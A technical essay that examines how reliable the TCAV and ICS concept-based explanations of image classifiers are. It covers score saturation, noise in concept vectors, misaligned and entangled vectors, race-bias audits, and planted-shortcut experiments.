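Part of the case for ICS comes from the coloured-bars network, a control classifier, meaning a model whose true reliance on concepts is known. The network used only orientation, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of three layers. Schrouff and colleagues checked the network's reliance on colour directly by repainting the bars, which changed the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average.

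The sensitivities for colour were mostly positive in the first two layers and negative in the third, so the direction of the supposed effect depended on the layer. ICS gave colour a score close to zero. In the paper's examples, its score for orientation was about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and about −50 for horizontal ones.

The likely reason is that training never forced the network's response to colour to be exactly zero. A small leftover response can push in the same direction for most pictures, and in a sign count it counts the same as a large one. The basketball scores could have the same explanation. A step towards darker skin might raise the probability of "basketball" for most pictures and most versions of the CAV, but by too little to ever change a label. Both results would then be right, and they would disagree only if one read the TCAV score as a measure of the effect's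 size.

Sometimes the sensitivity score has the wrong sign. *Cause and Effect* (2021) describes an AlexNet trained on captioned pictures designed so that the caption "cat" conflicted with the class "dog". Yet in the network's fifth layer, the sensitivity of "dog" to the caption "cat" was positive for every sample. Measuring the size of the sensitivity as well as its sign would not correct such an error.

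### How far to trust a score of zero

An ICS near zero can mean that the model does not rely on the concept, or that the CAV is a poor estimate of the concept's direction. For the last layer of a two-class model, with a baseline at which the model is undecided, Schrouff and colleagues derive

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where p is the predicted probability and θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights that produce the logit. With a cosine of 0.9, the first factor is 0.81; with a cosine of 0.1, it is 0.01. Noise in the CAV tends to turn it away from the weights, and squaring the cosine makes the loss worse. The researchers themselves point out that a poor CAV could make ICS dramatically small.

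The noise grows when a layer has many units and the auditor has few pictures. On the coloured bars, cutting the number of pictures per unit from 30 to 0.1 shrank the ICS gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. The basketball audit used about 100 pictures for each side of the race concept, and EfficientNet-B3's final feature layer has 1,536 units, so there were about 0.13 pictures per unit unless the researchers added altered copies. The race classifier also reached only 75%, compared with 94% for gender, so the ICS result for race is weaker evidence than the one for gender.

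The choice of baseline also changes the scores. Schrouff and colleagues tested this on pictures made by pasting objects onto unrelated scenes. They trained one model to name the object and another to name the scene. They then took a concept's score in the model that needed it and subtracted its highest score in the model that did not. For "bedroom", in the last layer of a ResNet50, this difference in ICS was 0.90 with a baseline that removed the concept, 0.19 with a black image, and 0.04 with an activation that left the model as uncertain as possible.

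ICS can also miss a concept that a model needs. In an earlier layer of the same network, the difference for "bird" was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.19, although the object model had to recognise birds. TCAV did no better, since its interval for "bird" in the last layer ran from 0 to 1.

The researchers say that a black baseline gave results consistent with the white one on the ImageNet pictures. They say the same of three other architectures, although the detailed comparison in their appendix covers only zebras.

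Another difficulty is that many of the basketball pictures show only a ball, with no player whose skin colour could affect the prediction. In the others, lighter-skinned and darker-skinned players may lie on opposite sides of the white image along the CAV. Their ICS values would then have opposite signs, as the two kinds of bar do, and would partly cancel in the average. Schrouff and colleagues compared the whole distribution of ICS with chance, which should reveal strong reliance as a wide spread of values, but a moderate effect in a minority of the pictures would be easier to miss.

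Some evidence suggests that ICS helps people predict what a network will do, at least for zebras. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 people who work in machine learning to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with concept scores for the whole class, and 82% when they also saw the ICS values for each picture. Class-wide scores alone, the kind behind the race result, did not help. Some participants also wondered whether they could trust a score of zero.

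### Why sign counts saturate

At a layer that feeds the logit through a weighted sum, the gradient is the same list of weights, w, for every picture. Every picture therefore has the same sensitivity to a single CAV, v, so that CAV can only score 0 or 1. The score is 1 whether the sensitivity, w · v, is 5 or 0.0005.

The calculation no longer uses the pictures of the class. Aslam and colleagues take advantage of this to save time, because an auditor can compute the score at such a layer without running any zebra or basketball pictures through the network. For the same reason, the score cannot measure how the concept's effect varies within the class.

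Averaged over many retrained CAVs, the score at such a layer is the share of CAVs for which w · v comes out positive, so it reflects how reliably the CAV leans one way. Schnoor and colleagues make this precise with a simple model. They treat the sensitivity of one picture as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the number of pictures used to build the CAV. The expected score is then

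Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ/σ is 0.1, the expected score is 0.74 with 40 pictures, 0.90 with 160 and 0.98 with 400. The classifier and the true effect of the concept are the same in all three cases.

The basketball scores have a complication, because Schrouff and colleagues take the gradient of the probability, which depends on the other classes too. At a layer that feeds the logits linearly, this gradient is

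p(1 − p) × (w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of the other classes' weights, each counted in proportion to the probability the network gives that class for the picture, so the sign can now differ between pictures. For instance, a step towards darker skin might favour "basketball" when the main rival is "volleyball" but not when it is another class. A score of 0.91 could therefore come from differences in sign between pictures, between retrained CAVs, or both, and the paper does not separate the two.

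### The race signal near GoogleNet's output

Kim and colleagues found that the signal for race in the ping-pong class grew stronger towards GoogleNet's output. Saturation could cause this increase without a larger effect on the prediction, because the mixture of positive and negative signs that can keep a score moderate in early layers disappears in the last block.

Less noise in the CAV would push the scores further apart. By the formula above, halving the noise has the same effect as using four times as many pictures. A concept that scored 0.74 in one layer would score 0.90 in the next if the CAV's noise halved and the average sensitivity stayed the same. This explanation is an inference from the later theory, and the race signal may really have grown. Checking this would require the sizes of the sensitivities and a way to compare them across layers, but Kim and colleagues published only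 the scores.

High scores in several late layers are also weaker confirmation than they seem, because the layers' results are not independent. Aslam and colleagues compared late layers with the penultimate one, measuring agreement as one minus the difference in TCAV score. Across four architectures and five datasets, agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one.

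One simple remedy, which Kim and colleagues mention, is to average the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. *CEBaB* (2022), which tests explanations of text classifiers, uses the raw sensitivity. This keeps the difference between 5 and 0.0005, but sensitivities have no natural scale, so a value of 5 in one layer may mean something different in another. Counting signs avoids this problem. To compare the sensitivities with changes in probability, *CEBaB* squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1.

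### Why more pictures may not steady the score

Using more random pictures makes a CAV more stable, but not always its TCAV score. A picture's sensitivity can keep switching sign if its true value is zero or almost zero, and because all the pictures share one CAV, many of them can switch together.

For one layer of a ResNet-50, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted the variance of the TCAV score as 0.0396/N + 0.00134, where N here is the number of random pictures. Going from 10 random pictures to 300 would reduce the standard deviation only from about 0.07 to 0.04, because adding pictures doesn't reduce the second term. The remaining variation was much larger for a small network that predicts income from census data. With one standard way of fitting the CAV, the score for the concept "female" kept a standard deviation of about 0.27.

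Averaging over independent runs makes a published score easier to reproduce. It does not show whether the concept has a large effect, and it does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the concept images, which Wenkmann and Garreau keep fixed. If the CAV is simply the difference between the average activations of the two sets, Schnoor and colleagues give its covariance as

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of comparison and concept images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how much the activations vary within each set. Adding comparison images shrinks only the first term. With 100 concept images, the second term stays at Σ₂/100, so another auditor who collected a different 100 could get a noticeably different CAV. For a relative concept such as darker against lighter skin, the auditor has to choose the images on both sides, and a large supply of random photographs is of no use.

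### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues tackles the borderline pictures directly. Each picture contributes a number between 0 and 1, depending on how large its sensitivity is compared with the noise in the CAV:

α-TCAV = average over the class of Φ(κ × S(x)/τ(x))

S(x) is the picture's sensitivity, τ(x) is the standard deviation of that sensitivity caused by noise in the CAV, and κ sets how steep the function is. A picture contributes almost 1 if its sensitivity is far above zero, almost 0 if it is far below zero, and 0.5 if it is zero. As κ grows, the formula approaches the ordinary sign count.

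The five zebra pictures from the earlier example had sensitivities of 2.0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and a TCAV score of 0.8. If τ is 0.5 for each picture and κ is 1, the smooth score is 0.78. Suppose a retrained CAV changes the third picture's sensitivity from −0.2 to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. The ordinary TCAV score rises from 0.8 to 1, while the smooth score rises from 0.78 to 0.82.

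Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values of κ for different purposes. With κ = 1 and no prior assumption about the effect, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s separate CAVs, but needs only one CAV and has no larger variance. For a picture whose true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower. They therefore advise putting all the available pictures into a single CAV, whereas Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them among several. The guarantee assumes that the auditor knows the noise exactly, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it.

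The test used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs for each setting. The version that matches the average over several CAVs had the lowest variance of the four methods compared. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so an auditor who only wants to know which concepts rank highest would gain little.

The smooth score still does not measure the size of an effect. As the auditor adds pictures to both the concept and comparison sets, τ shrinks, and even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually becomes many times larger than the noise. Its contribution to the score then approaches 1, so a model with a faint but consistent response to colour could still get a high score for colour. At a layer that feeds the logit linearly, the score for a single CAV can take values between 0 and 1, but it is still the same for every picture. If α-TCAV with κ = 1 also gave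 0.91 for race in the basketball class, the probability that a step towards the concept raises the prediction would average 91%, but the ICS could still be almost zero.

Smoothing also does not change the direction of the CAV. In the bird photographs, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly point towards those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction that gave the species equal weight. For some attribute-class pairs, the share of positive sensitivities differed considerably between the two directions. They conclude that smoothing can account for noise in a CAV but cannot remove this kind of confounding.

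## Concept vectors that pick up the wrong feature

A TCAV result can mislead if its vector represents something other than the concept the auditor named it after. The linear classifier behind a CAV labelled "stripes" or "race" is trained to separate two sets of pictures, and it can use any difference between them. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a "CEO" CAV. The top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits and ties. They presented the ranking mainly as evidence that CAVs work, but it also suggests that their "CEO" vector partly represented clothing.

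A CAV is aligned if it captures the concept it is named after, and misaligned if it instead captures something that often accompanies that concept. A misaligned CAV can mislead an auditor even when every later step of the calculation is correct.

### A horse detector trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a CAV can perform without its concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, they trained an ordinary CAV on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not.

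They then built a deliberately misaligned CAV. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Run the ordinary horse classifier on more pictures without horses.
2. Collect 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
3. Train a new classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new pictures, half of which really do contain a horse.

The new classifier's training data contains no horses, so it can only have learned what the false positives have in common. Averaged over the 148 objects, these classifiers were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the misaligned vectors beat guessing by 24 points and the ordinary CAVs by 31. An auditor who saw 74% accuracy would probably accept the vector.

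The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between an ordinary CAV and its misaligned counterpart was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Some of that resemblance comes from the procedure. The ordinary classifier selected the false positives, so they were bound to lie on its "horse" side, and both classifiers used the same pictures as negative examples. The 0.62 therefore probably overstates how much of an ordinary CAV is spurious. The false positives also sometimes shared real features with the object. Those for "dog" tended to show other animals, so a vector built from them may represent "animal" rather than a background. The shared features were less relevant for "building", where they were sky, and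 for "car", where they were roads and buildings.

High accuracy on new pictures does not show that a CAV has learned the right feature, because the new pictures usually come from the same collection and contain the same coincidences. Accuracy on the training pictures is even less informative. The classifiers separated those pictures perfectly for all 148 objects, but the layer had far more units than there were pictures, so many different boundaries fit equally well, including ones that depend on grass or sky.

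### Measures other than accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures. Hard accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on test pictures with randomly replaced backgrounds. The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the activation moves along the CAV under changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the picture or removing its colour.

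A concept activation vector (CAV) can also be trained to match the outline of the object. Another method gives each feature the same weight wherever it appears in the picture, which leaves the classifier fewer ways to fit coincidences in the data.

| How the CAV was fitted | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 83% | 55% | 0.16 |
| Standard classifier, same weights everywhere | 85% | 57% | 0.19 |
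| Object outlines | 63% | 59% | 0.23 |
| Object outlines, same weights everywhere | 73% | 61% | 0.23 |

The standard classifier loses most of its advantage over guessing when the background changes. The outline method has the lowest ordinary accuracy but is less affected by the change, so an auditor who chose between the two by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that depends more on the background.

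Even the best hard accuracy is only 61%, and the background may not explain the whole drop. A horse pasted onto an unrelated scene looks unnatural, which may make the network process it badly. Some objects also filled as little as 1% of the picture. Object size affects the meaning of the segmentation score too, since 0.16 would be poor for an object that fills half the picture but good for one that fills 5% of it.

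Robustness seems the least useful of the three. The standard classifier scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on every change, including new backgrounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would also score close to 1, because almost any change to the activations is nearly perpendicular to it.

Heat maps showed that the CAV for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, a problem that would not have been visible in the numbers. The researchers suspect that the vector was detecting sky. Giving each feature the same weight at every position in the image made this much less common.

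Some TCAV scores can still be informative when the CAV is misaligned. In a test of the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a step along the CAV raised the prediction for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and for most other classes about half the time. This held for every way of fitting the CAV. But telling dogs from mostly unrelated classes is easier than telling whether a basketball classifier relies on a player's skin or on the jersey next to it.

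The experiments used a single network and objects with clear outlines, whereas perceived race is not an object. An auditor could outline a face to exclude the shirt and the background, but hair, make-up, expression and lighting would still be inside the outline.

A concept vector also depends on the images it was learned from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to learn vectors for 32 concepts from each of two labelled photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Although the vectors detected their concepts fairly well, the two versions of a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.078. For "rock" it was slightly negative. The researchers suspect that this is because the collections differ. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. Two auditors testing the same concept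 may therefore be testing different directions. The low similarity does not prove that the two versions mean different things, because two samples from one collection would also give somewhat different vectors.

### Layers, entanglement and position

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three properties of CAVs that can make a score misleading. They ran many of their tests on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

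CAVs for the same concept are inconsistent across layers. The "striped" vectors in two layers would be consistent if adding the earlier one and running the network forward had the same effect as adding the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the calculation between the layers to be a linear function plus one that repeats at intervals of exactly the CAV, which is unlikely in a real network. In one Elements test, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the prediction for a class in one layer and lower it in the next, although the CAVs separated shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

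Such conflicts are fairly common. Of the combinations of concept and class tested on ImageNet, 2% had layers evenly split between positive and negative influence, and in 14% at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite influence to the rest. For Elements, the figures were 5.5% and 23%. The researchers recommend testing several layers.

A CAV can also be entangled, meaning it represents a second concept along with the intended one. To show this, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on different versions of Elements. In the original, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, but in an altered version only triangles were red. The researchers then tested the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape.

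In the original version, "stripes" and "triangle" were the only concepts with high scores across several layers. In the altered version, "red" also scored highly, and its CAV was closer to the CAV for "triangle" than before. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably wasn't using red and attribute the high score to entanglement.

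Perfect accuracy does not show whether the network uses red. In the altered pictures, anything both red and striped must be a striped triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making a mistake. A picture of a red striped square would test this, but the altered dataset contains none. An auditor of a real model has the same problem when two features almost always occur together, because the CAV may mix them and the model may use either one.

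An auditor can look for entanglement by calculating the cosine similarity between every pair of CAVs and comparing it with the concepts' meanings. For example, the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" versions of a feature should not point in the same direction. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found overlapping vectors for "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity portraits, because both often appear in pictures of men. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a concept's score "absorbs the contribution of the concepts it is correlated with".

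Erogullari and colleagues reduce the overlap by penalizing CAVs that are not perpendicular to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer detect their concepts, so they monitor detection while adjusting the vectors. Detection got only slightly worse in their tests. But the method only separates concepts that someone has labelled. An auditor with labels for "East Asian" and "red shirt" could use it to separate the two, but not to separate either from the lighting in a sports hall if nobody had labelled the lighting.

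The third property is dependence on position. If the stripes in the concept images are always on the right, the CAV may represent "stripes on the right". In a network whose activations form a grid matching the image, an auditor can check for this by comparing the sizes of the CAV's entries at each grid position. Similar sizes across the grid suggest that position does not matter. Position dependence is a concern when the concept images are portraits, because portraits usually have a large face in the middle, while the players in a sports photograph may have small faces anywhere in the frame.

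### Portraits against random pictures

Suppose an auditor collects portraits of East Asian people and trains a CAV to separate them from random pictures of landscapes, furniture and animals. The largest difference between the two sets is that one contains faces. The classifier could reach almost perfect accuracy without learning anything about race, and the resulting vector might mostly represent the presence of a face.

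A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can even reverse a result. Imagine a layer with two perpendicular directions, one for "face present" and one that runs from group B towards group A. Compared with random pictures, portraits of either group lie 10 units further along the face direction. Portraits of A also lie 2 units towards A, and portraits of B 2 units towards B. Take the CAV to be the difference between the average activations, scaled to length one. Now suppose the classifier's logit rises by 1 for each unit of "face" and falls by 1 for each unit towards A:

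| Concept images | Comparison images | CAV | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | random | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.78 |
| Group B | random | (0.98, −0.20) | 1.18 |
| Group A | Group B | (0, 1) | −1.00 |

When portraits of each group are compared with random pictures, both groups have a positive sensitivity, and their CAVs are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. An auditor who tested only group A would conclude that looking like a member of that group raises the prediction, but in this example it lowers the prediction. Comparing the groups directly gives the correct sign, so Kim and colleagues' relative concepts were a better choice for race than comparing portraits with random pictures would have been.

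The choice of comparison pictures can also change the CAV for a medical concept. When Nicolson and colleagues built CAVs for features of skin lesions, random comparison pictures gave accuracies of only 50–65%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when they used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. But the CAVs for some opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now more similar to each other than to any other CAV, probably because both used the same comparison pictures. The researchers concluded that they could not interpret the scores from either set of CAVs.

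Comparison images are safest when they differ from the concept images only in the concept. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) draws some of its concept sets and their comparison images from benign lesions only, so that they don't also differ in diagnosis. Schrouff and colleagues similarly compared darker-skinned basketball players with lighter-skinned ones, "in an attempt to control for clothing, background or occupation biases". Both sets show basketball players, so a jersey or a hoop should not help much to tell the sets apart.

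The control is only approximate, because the two sets of pictures could still differ in venue. For gender, the researchers contrasted pictures of men with pictures of women, but do not say that everyone pictured was a player. Hair, clothing and setting probably differ more between these two sets. This may partly explain why a linear classifier separated gender more accurately than race, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the gender vector is better aligned.

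### Who decides the labels

Schrouff and colleagues report in their supplement that they downloaded pictures of people automatically from Google's image search and manually removed unsuitable ones, such as drawings or pictures with watermarks. They labelled skin tone from appearance, and gender from appearance, captions and web links, such as a link containing the words "Women League".

Labels taken from captions can pick up other features. If a search finds women by the name of a league, many of the pictures will also show that league's uniforms and venues. The "race" label is also too broad, because the researchers only compared darker skin with lighter skin. That comparison could not test the ping-pong claim, because skin tone alone does not distinguish East Asian people from everyone else.

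The researchers acknowledge that they did not obtain consent from the people in the pictures, such as the basketball players. They say a real audit should address this, for example by using pictures of people who have consented and described their own demographics. Few existing collections would help. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reviews 27 collections used in fairness tests. Most were scraped from the internet, and only four mention consent.

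Perceived labels can still be useful when people have described themselves. A network's only input is the picture, so its output may depend on how someone looks even if that person identifies differently. An auditor could record both the person's own description and several viewers' judgements, then check whether the result depends on which label is used.

### A picture set for the ping-pong question

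A better test of ping-pong balls and race would photograph volunteers from several groups playing table tennis in the same hall, with the same equipment, camera position and kit. It would also photograph people from the same groups without the sport. Each person could wear red in some pictures and blue in others, because the original remark was about Asian people dressed in red. The auditor could then build a separate CAV for each feature:

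| CAV | Concept images | Comparison images | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived group | East Asian people | people from the other groups | sport, shirts, setting |
| Shirt colour | people in red | the same people in blue | people, sport, setting |
| Table tennis | people playing | the same people without bat, ball or table | people, shirts, setting |

An auditor can check the group vector by training it only on pictures of players and testing whether it still separates the groups in pictures without table tennis. If it fails, it was probably relying on something about how the players appeared in the sports pictures. If it succeeds, the auditor can calculate the TCAV score for "ping-pong ball" twice, once with a group vector built from players and once with one built from non-players. A clear difference between the scores would suggest that at least one vector includes something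 besides the group.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher) uses a related check on networks trained to predict concepts directly. It compares accuracy on pictures where two correlated concepts are both present or both absent with accuracy on pictures where only one is present. For ping-pong, the pictures with only one concept would show East Asian people who aren't playing the sport, or players from other groups.

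Their experiments also suggest how balanced the set needs to be. They trained networks on artificial scenes in which two shapes, a ring and a many-sided ball, tended to appear together, then tested them on scenes where they did not. The networks always recognised the ring, but accuracy for the ball fell once the correlation reached about 0.9. With less training data, this drop began at lower correlations. The experiments tested networks rather than CAVs, but an auditor with a hundred pictures per concept should probably aim for no correlation between group, shirt and sport.

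Four groups, two shirt colours, and pictures with and without the sport make 16 combinations. Fifty pictures of each would make 800, but the number of different people matters more than the number of pictures. A volunteer can change shirts or put down the bat but cannot change groups, so the group vector has to compare different people. If each group had only five volunteers, the classifier could learn their faces, haircuts or glasses. The auditor would therefore need many volunteers in each group, and should test the vector on people whose pictures weren't used to build it.

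## Planted hospital tags: known and unknown correlations

Better pictures would give a better concept vector for race, but nobody knows in advance how much an ImageNet classifier relies on race, so there is no known value to check the score against. Researchers therefore plant a correlation. They add a mark to the training pictures of one class, train a network, check whether it uses the mark, and then test whether an explanation method reveals this. In these experiments, TCAV has generally detected a conspicuous mark when the auditor tested for that specific mark, but has done much worse when the auditor did not know what to look for.

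### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They made four versions of the dataset, each with a different amount of noise in the captions, and trained one network on each version. With 30% noise, for example, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the name of the picture's class.

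They measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as a reference for what it had learned. They then built one set of CAVs from pictures of the objects and another from captions, with all the other pixels in the picture shuffled.

The TCAV scores closely followed the reference, which was accuracy on images without captions. All four networks recognised cabs without captions, and the score for the image of the cab was high. For cucumbers, the networks trained on noisier captions had both higher accuracy without captions and higher TCAV scores for the image.

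The reference is only approximate because it shows whether a network can classify an image from the object alone, but not what the network does when the caption and the object disagree. A network that had learned to use both could do well without captions and still label a cab "cucumber" if that was the caption.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could get the same information from heat maps. They showed each of 50 online workers maps from a single network, trained with either perfect or completely random captions, and asked how important the object and the caption were to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. None of them saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show that people would understand those better.

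### Tags that contradict the picture

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, used the same three classes but tested their networks on wrongly tagged pictures. They tagged zebras with a "Z", taxis with a "T" and cucumbers with a "C", each in a coloured square at a random position. They trained five networks on datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures had tags, then tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, such as cucumbers with a "T". Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks misclassified as taxis.

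This time, TCAV's scores did not match the reference. They were correct for the network trained without tags, but in the other four, both objects and tags generally scored high, even though their importance, measured by accuracy, varied a lot. The researchers' own measure, which accounts for effect size as ICS does, matched the accuracy figures better.

Saturation could explain why this result differs from Kim and colleagues', especially if De Santis and colleagues calculated the TCAV scores at the last convolutional layer, close to the output, as they did for their own measure.

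In the fully tagged dataset, the "Z" was perfectly associated with zebras, but the network hardly used it. Instead, the network learned to label a picture "zebra" whenever it contained neither a "C" nor a "T". An auditor who tested only the "Z" might conclude that the tags had nothing to do with the zebra predictions.

TCAV did better in a simpler test. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) put a "U" or a "Z" on pictures of cars and planes. They trained three small networks, the first with the "U" on all of the cars, the second with it on half of them and the third with it on none. The importance that TCAV and the other methods they compared assigned to "U" for the class "car" fell from the first network to the third. But a method can pass this test just by ranking three very different networks correctly.

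### A hospital tag in hand X-rays

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which mark to test for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the auditor does not know. In its example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is a co-author.

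The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they tied one of three signals to a single class: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag was the letters "MGH", which appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

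Because a network may ignore a planted signal, Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance directly. They took pictures that did not contain the signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class. Then they added the signal and ran the network again:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to the chosen class

Suppose a network assigns 150 hand X-rays to stages other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes 135 of these predictions to "pre-puberty". Its spurious score is 135/150, or 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

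These thresholds make the right answer clear but limit the study to extreme cases. A network with a score of 0.4 would count as neither normal nor spurious, even though adding a tag would change two in five of these predictions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well TCAV detects partial reliance.

### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues evaluated each explanation method with three measures:

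| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | the spurious network's explanation of pictures with the signal, and the correct explanation | whether the method finds a signal that the auditor suspects |
| Unknown signal | the spurious and normal networks' explanations of pictures without the signal | whether anything looks wrong to an auditor who does not suspect it |
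| False alarm | the normal and spurious networks' explanations of pictures with the signal | whether the method blames a signal that the normal network does not use |

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and forearm, such as the wrist and finger joints, that a radiologist would examine to judge a child's age. A radiologist labelled the concept images. The researchers trained each CAV 100 times and compared the TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

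| Planted signal | When the auditor tests for it | When the auditor tests only the ordinary concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | detected | no significant difference from a normal network |
| Stripes | detected | no significant difference |
| Blur | missed | no significant difference |

The networks trained on blurred pictures had passed the 0.85 threshold, so TCAV missed a strong, confirmed shortcut even when the auditor tested for it, possibly because blurring removes different fine details from each picture. A single direction in the activations may capture blur less well than it captures a tag, which always looks the same.

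For the unknown signal, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the scores were the same. If each test compared six scores from one network with six from another, it could find a significant difference only if, at some cut-off, the share of scores below it differed between the networks by at least five-sixths. If the test pooled the concepts, it would miss a case in which "wrist" and "finger joint" exchanged scores. The ordinary concepts may have contained a weak sign of the problem that this comparison could not detect.

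Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heat maps, because its scores did not indicate that the normal networks relied on the planted signals. But their summary table for the tag shows no significant difference between normal and spurious networks on the false-alarm measure, and by their definition, similar explanations would mean more false alarms. The conclusion may still be right, but the table does not support it. The test also did not examine false alarms caused by correlations in the audit data.

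The evidence against heat maps is clearer. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. For hand X-rays, the average similarity in the spurious networks was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the type of heat map. In the normal networks, which did not use the tag, it was still between 0.46 and 0.61. An auditor seeing such a map could easily blame the tag for a prediction that did not depend on it.

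### Features missing from the concept list

The auditor tests each concept separately, and the TCAV scores do not have to add up to a total. A list of scores can therefore leave out a cause of the prediction without any sign that it is missing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two perpendicular directions, one for the hospital tag and one for the shape of the wrist. Three networks respond to them differently:

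| Network | Gradient (tag, wrist) | Sensitivity to "wrist" | Sensitivity to "tag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the wrist | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Uses both | (5, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Uses the tag and barely uses the wrist | (5, 0.2) | 0.2 | 5 |

If every picture has the same gradient, the TCAV score for "wrist" is 1 in all three networks. The tag has a large effect in two of them, but this effect doesn't change the score because the auditor multiplies the gradient by a CAV that has no tag component.

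The size of the sensitivity would help identify the third network, because its sensitivity to "wrist" is only 0.2. But the auditor would need a normal network for comparison to know that 0.2 is low, and the engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example has only one network.

An imperfect CAV might point partly in the tag's direction. If the "wrist" CAV were (0.1, 0.995), its sensitivity would be about 1.0 in the first network and 1.5 in the second. Both values are positive, so the TCAV score would still be 1. Even an auditor who noticed the increase would probably attribute it to the wrist.

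Some other concept methods can give misleading scores when the list leaves out the real cause. They explain the logit as a weighted sum of all the concepts on the list. Piratla and colleagues analyse a case with two concepts that are almost unrelated to the output, whose small overlaps with the real cause are β₁ and β₂. The two weights then have sizes

(1 − β₂)/(β₁ − β₂) and (1 − β₁)/(β₁ − β₂)

With overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01, the weights are 99 and −98. Both concepts look extremely important because subtracting one from the other happens to reconstruct the missing cause. Piratla and colleagues' method reduces the weights of concepts it cannot estimate reliably, which keeps both close to zero. TCAV avoids this particular error because it never fits the concepts together.

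### Would people deploy the model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The medians were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
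|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
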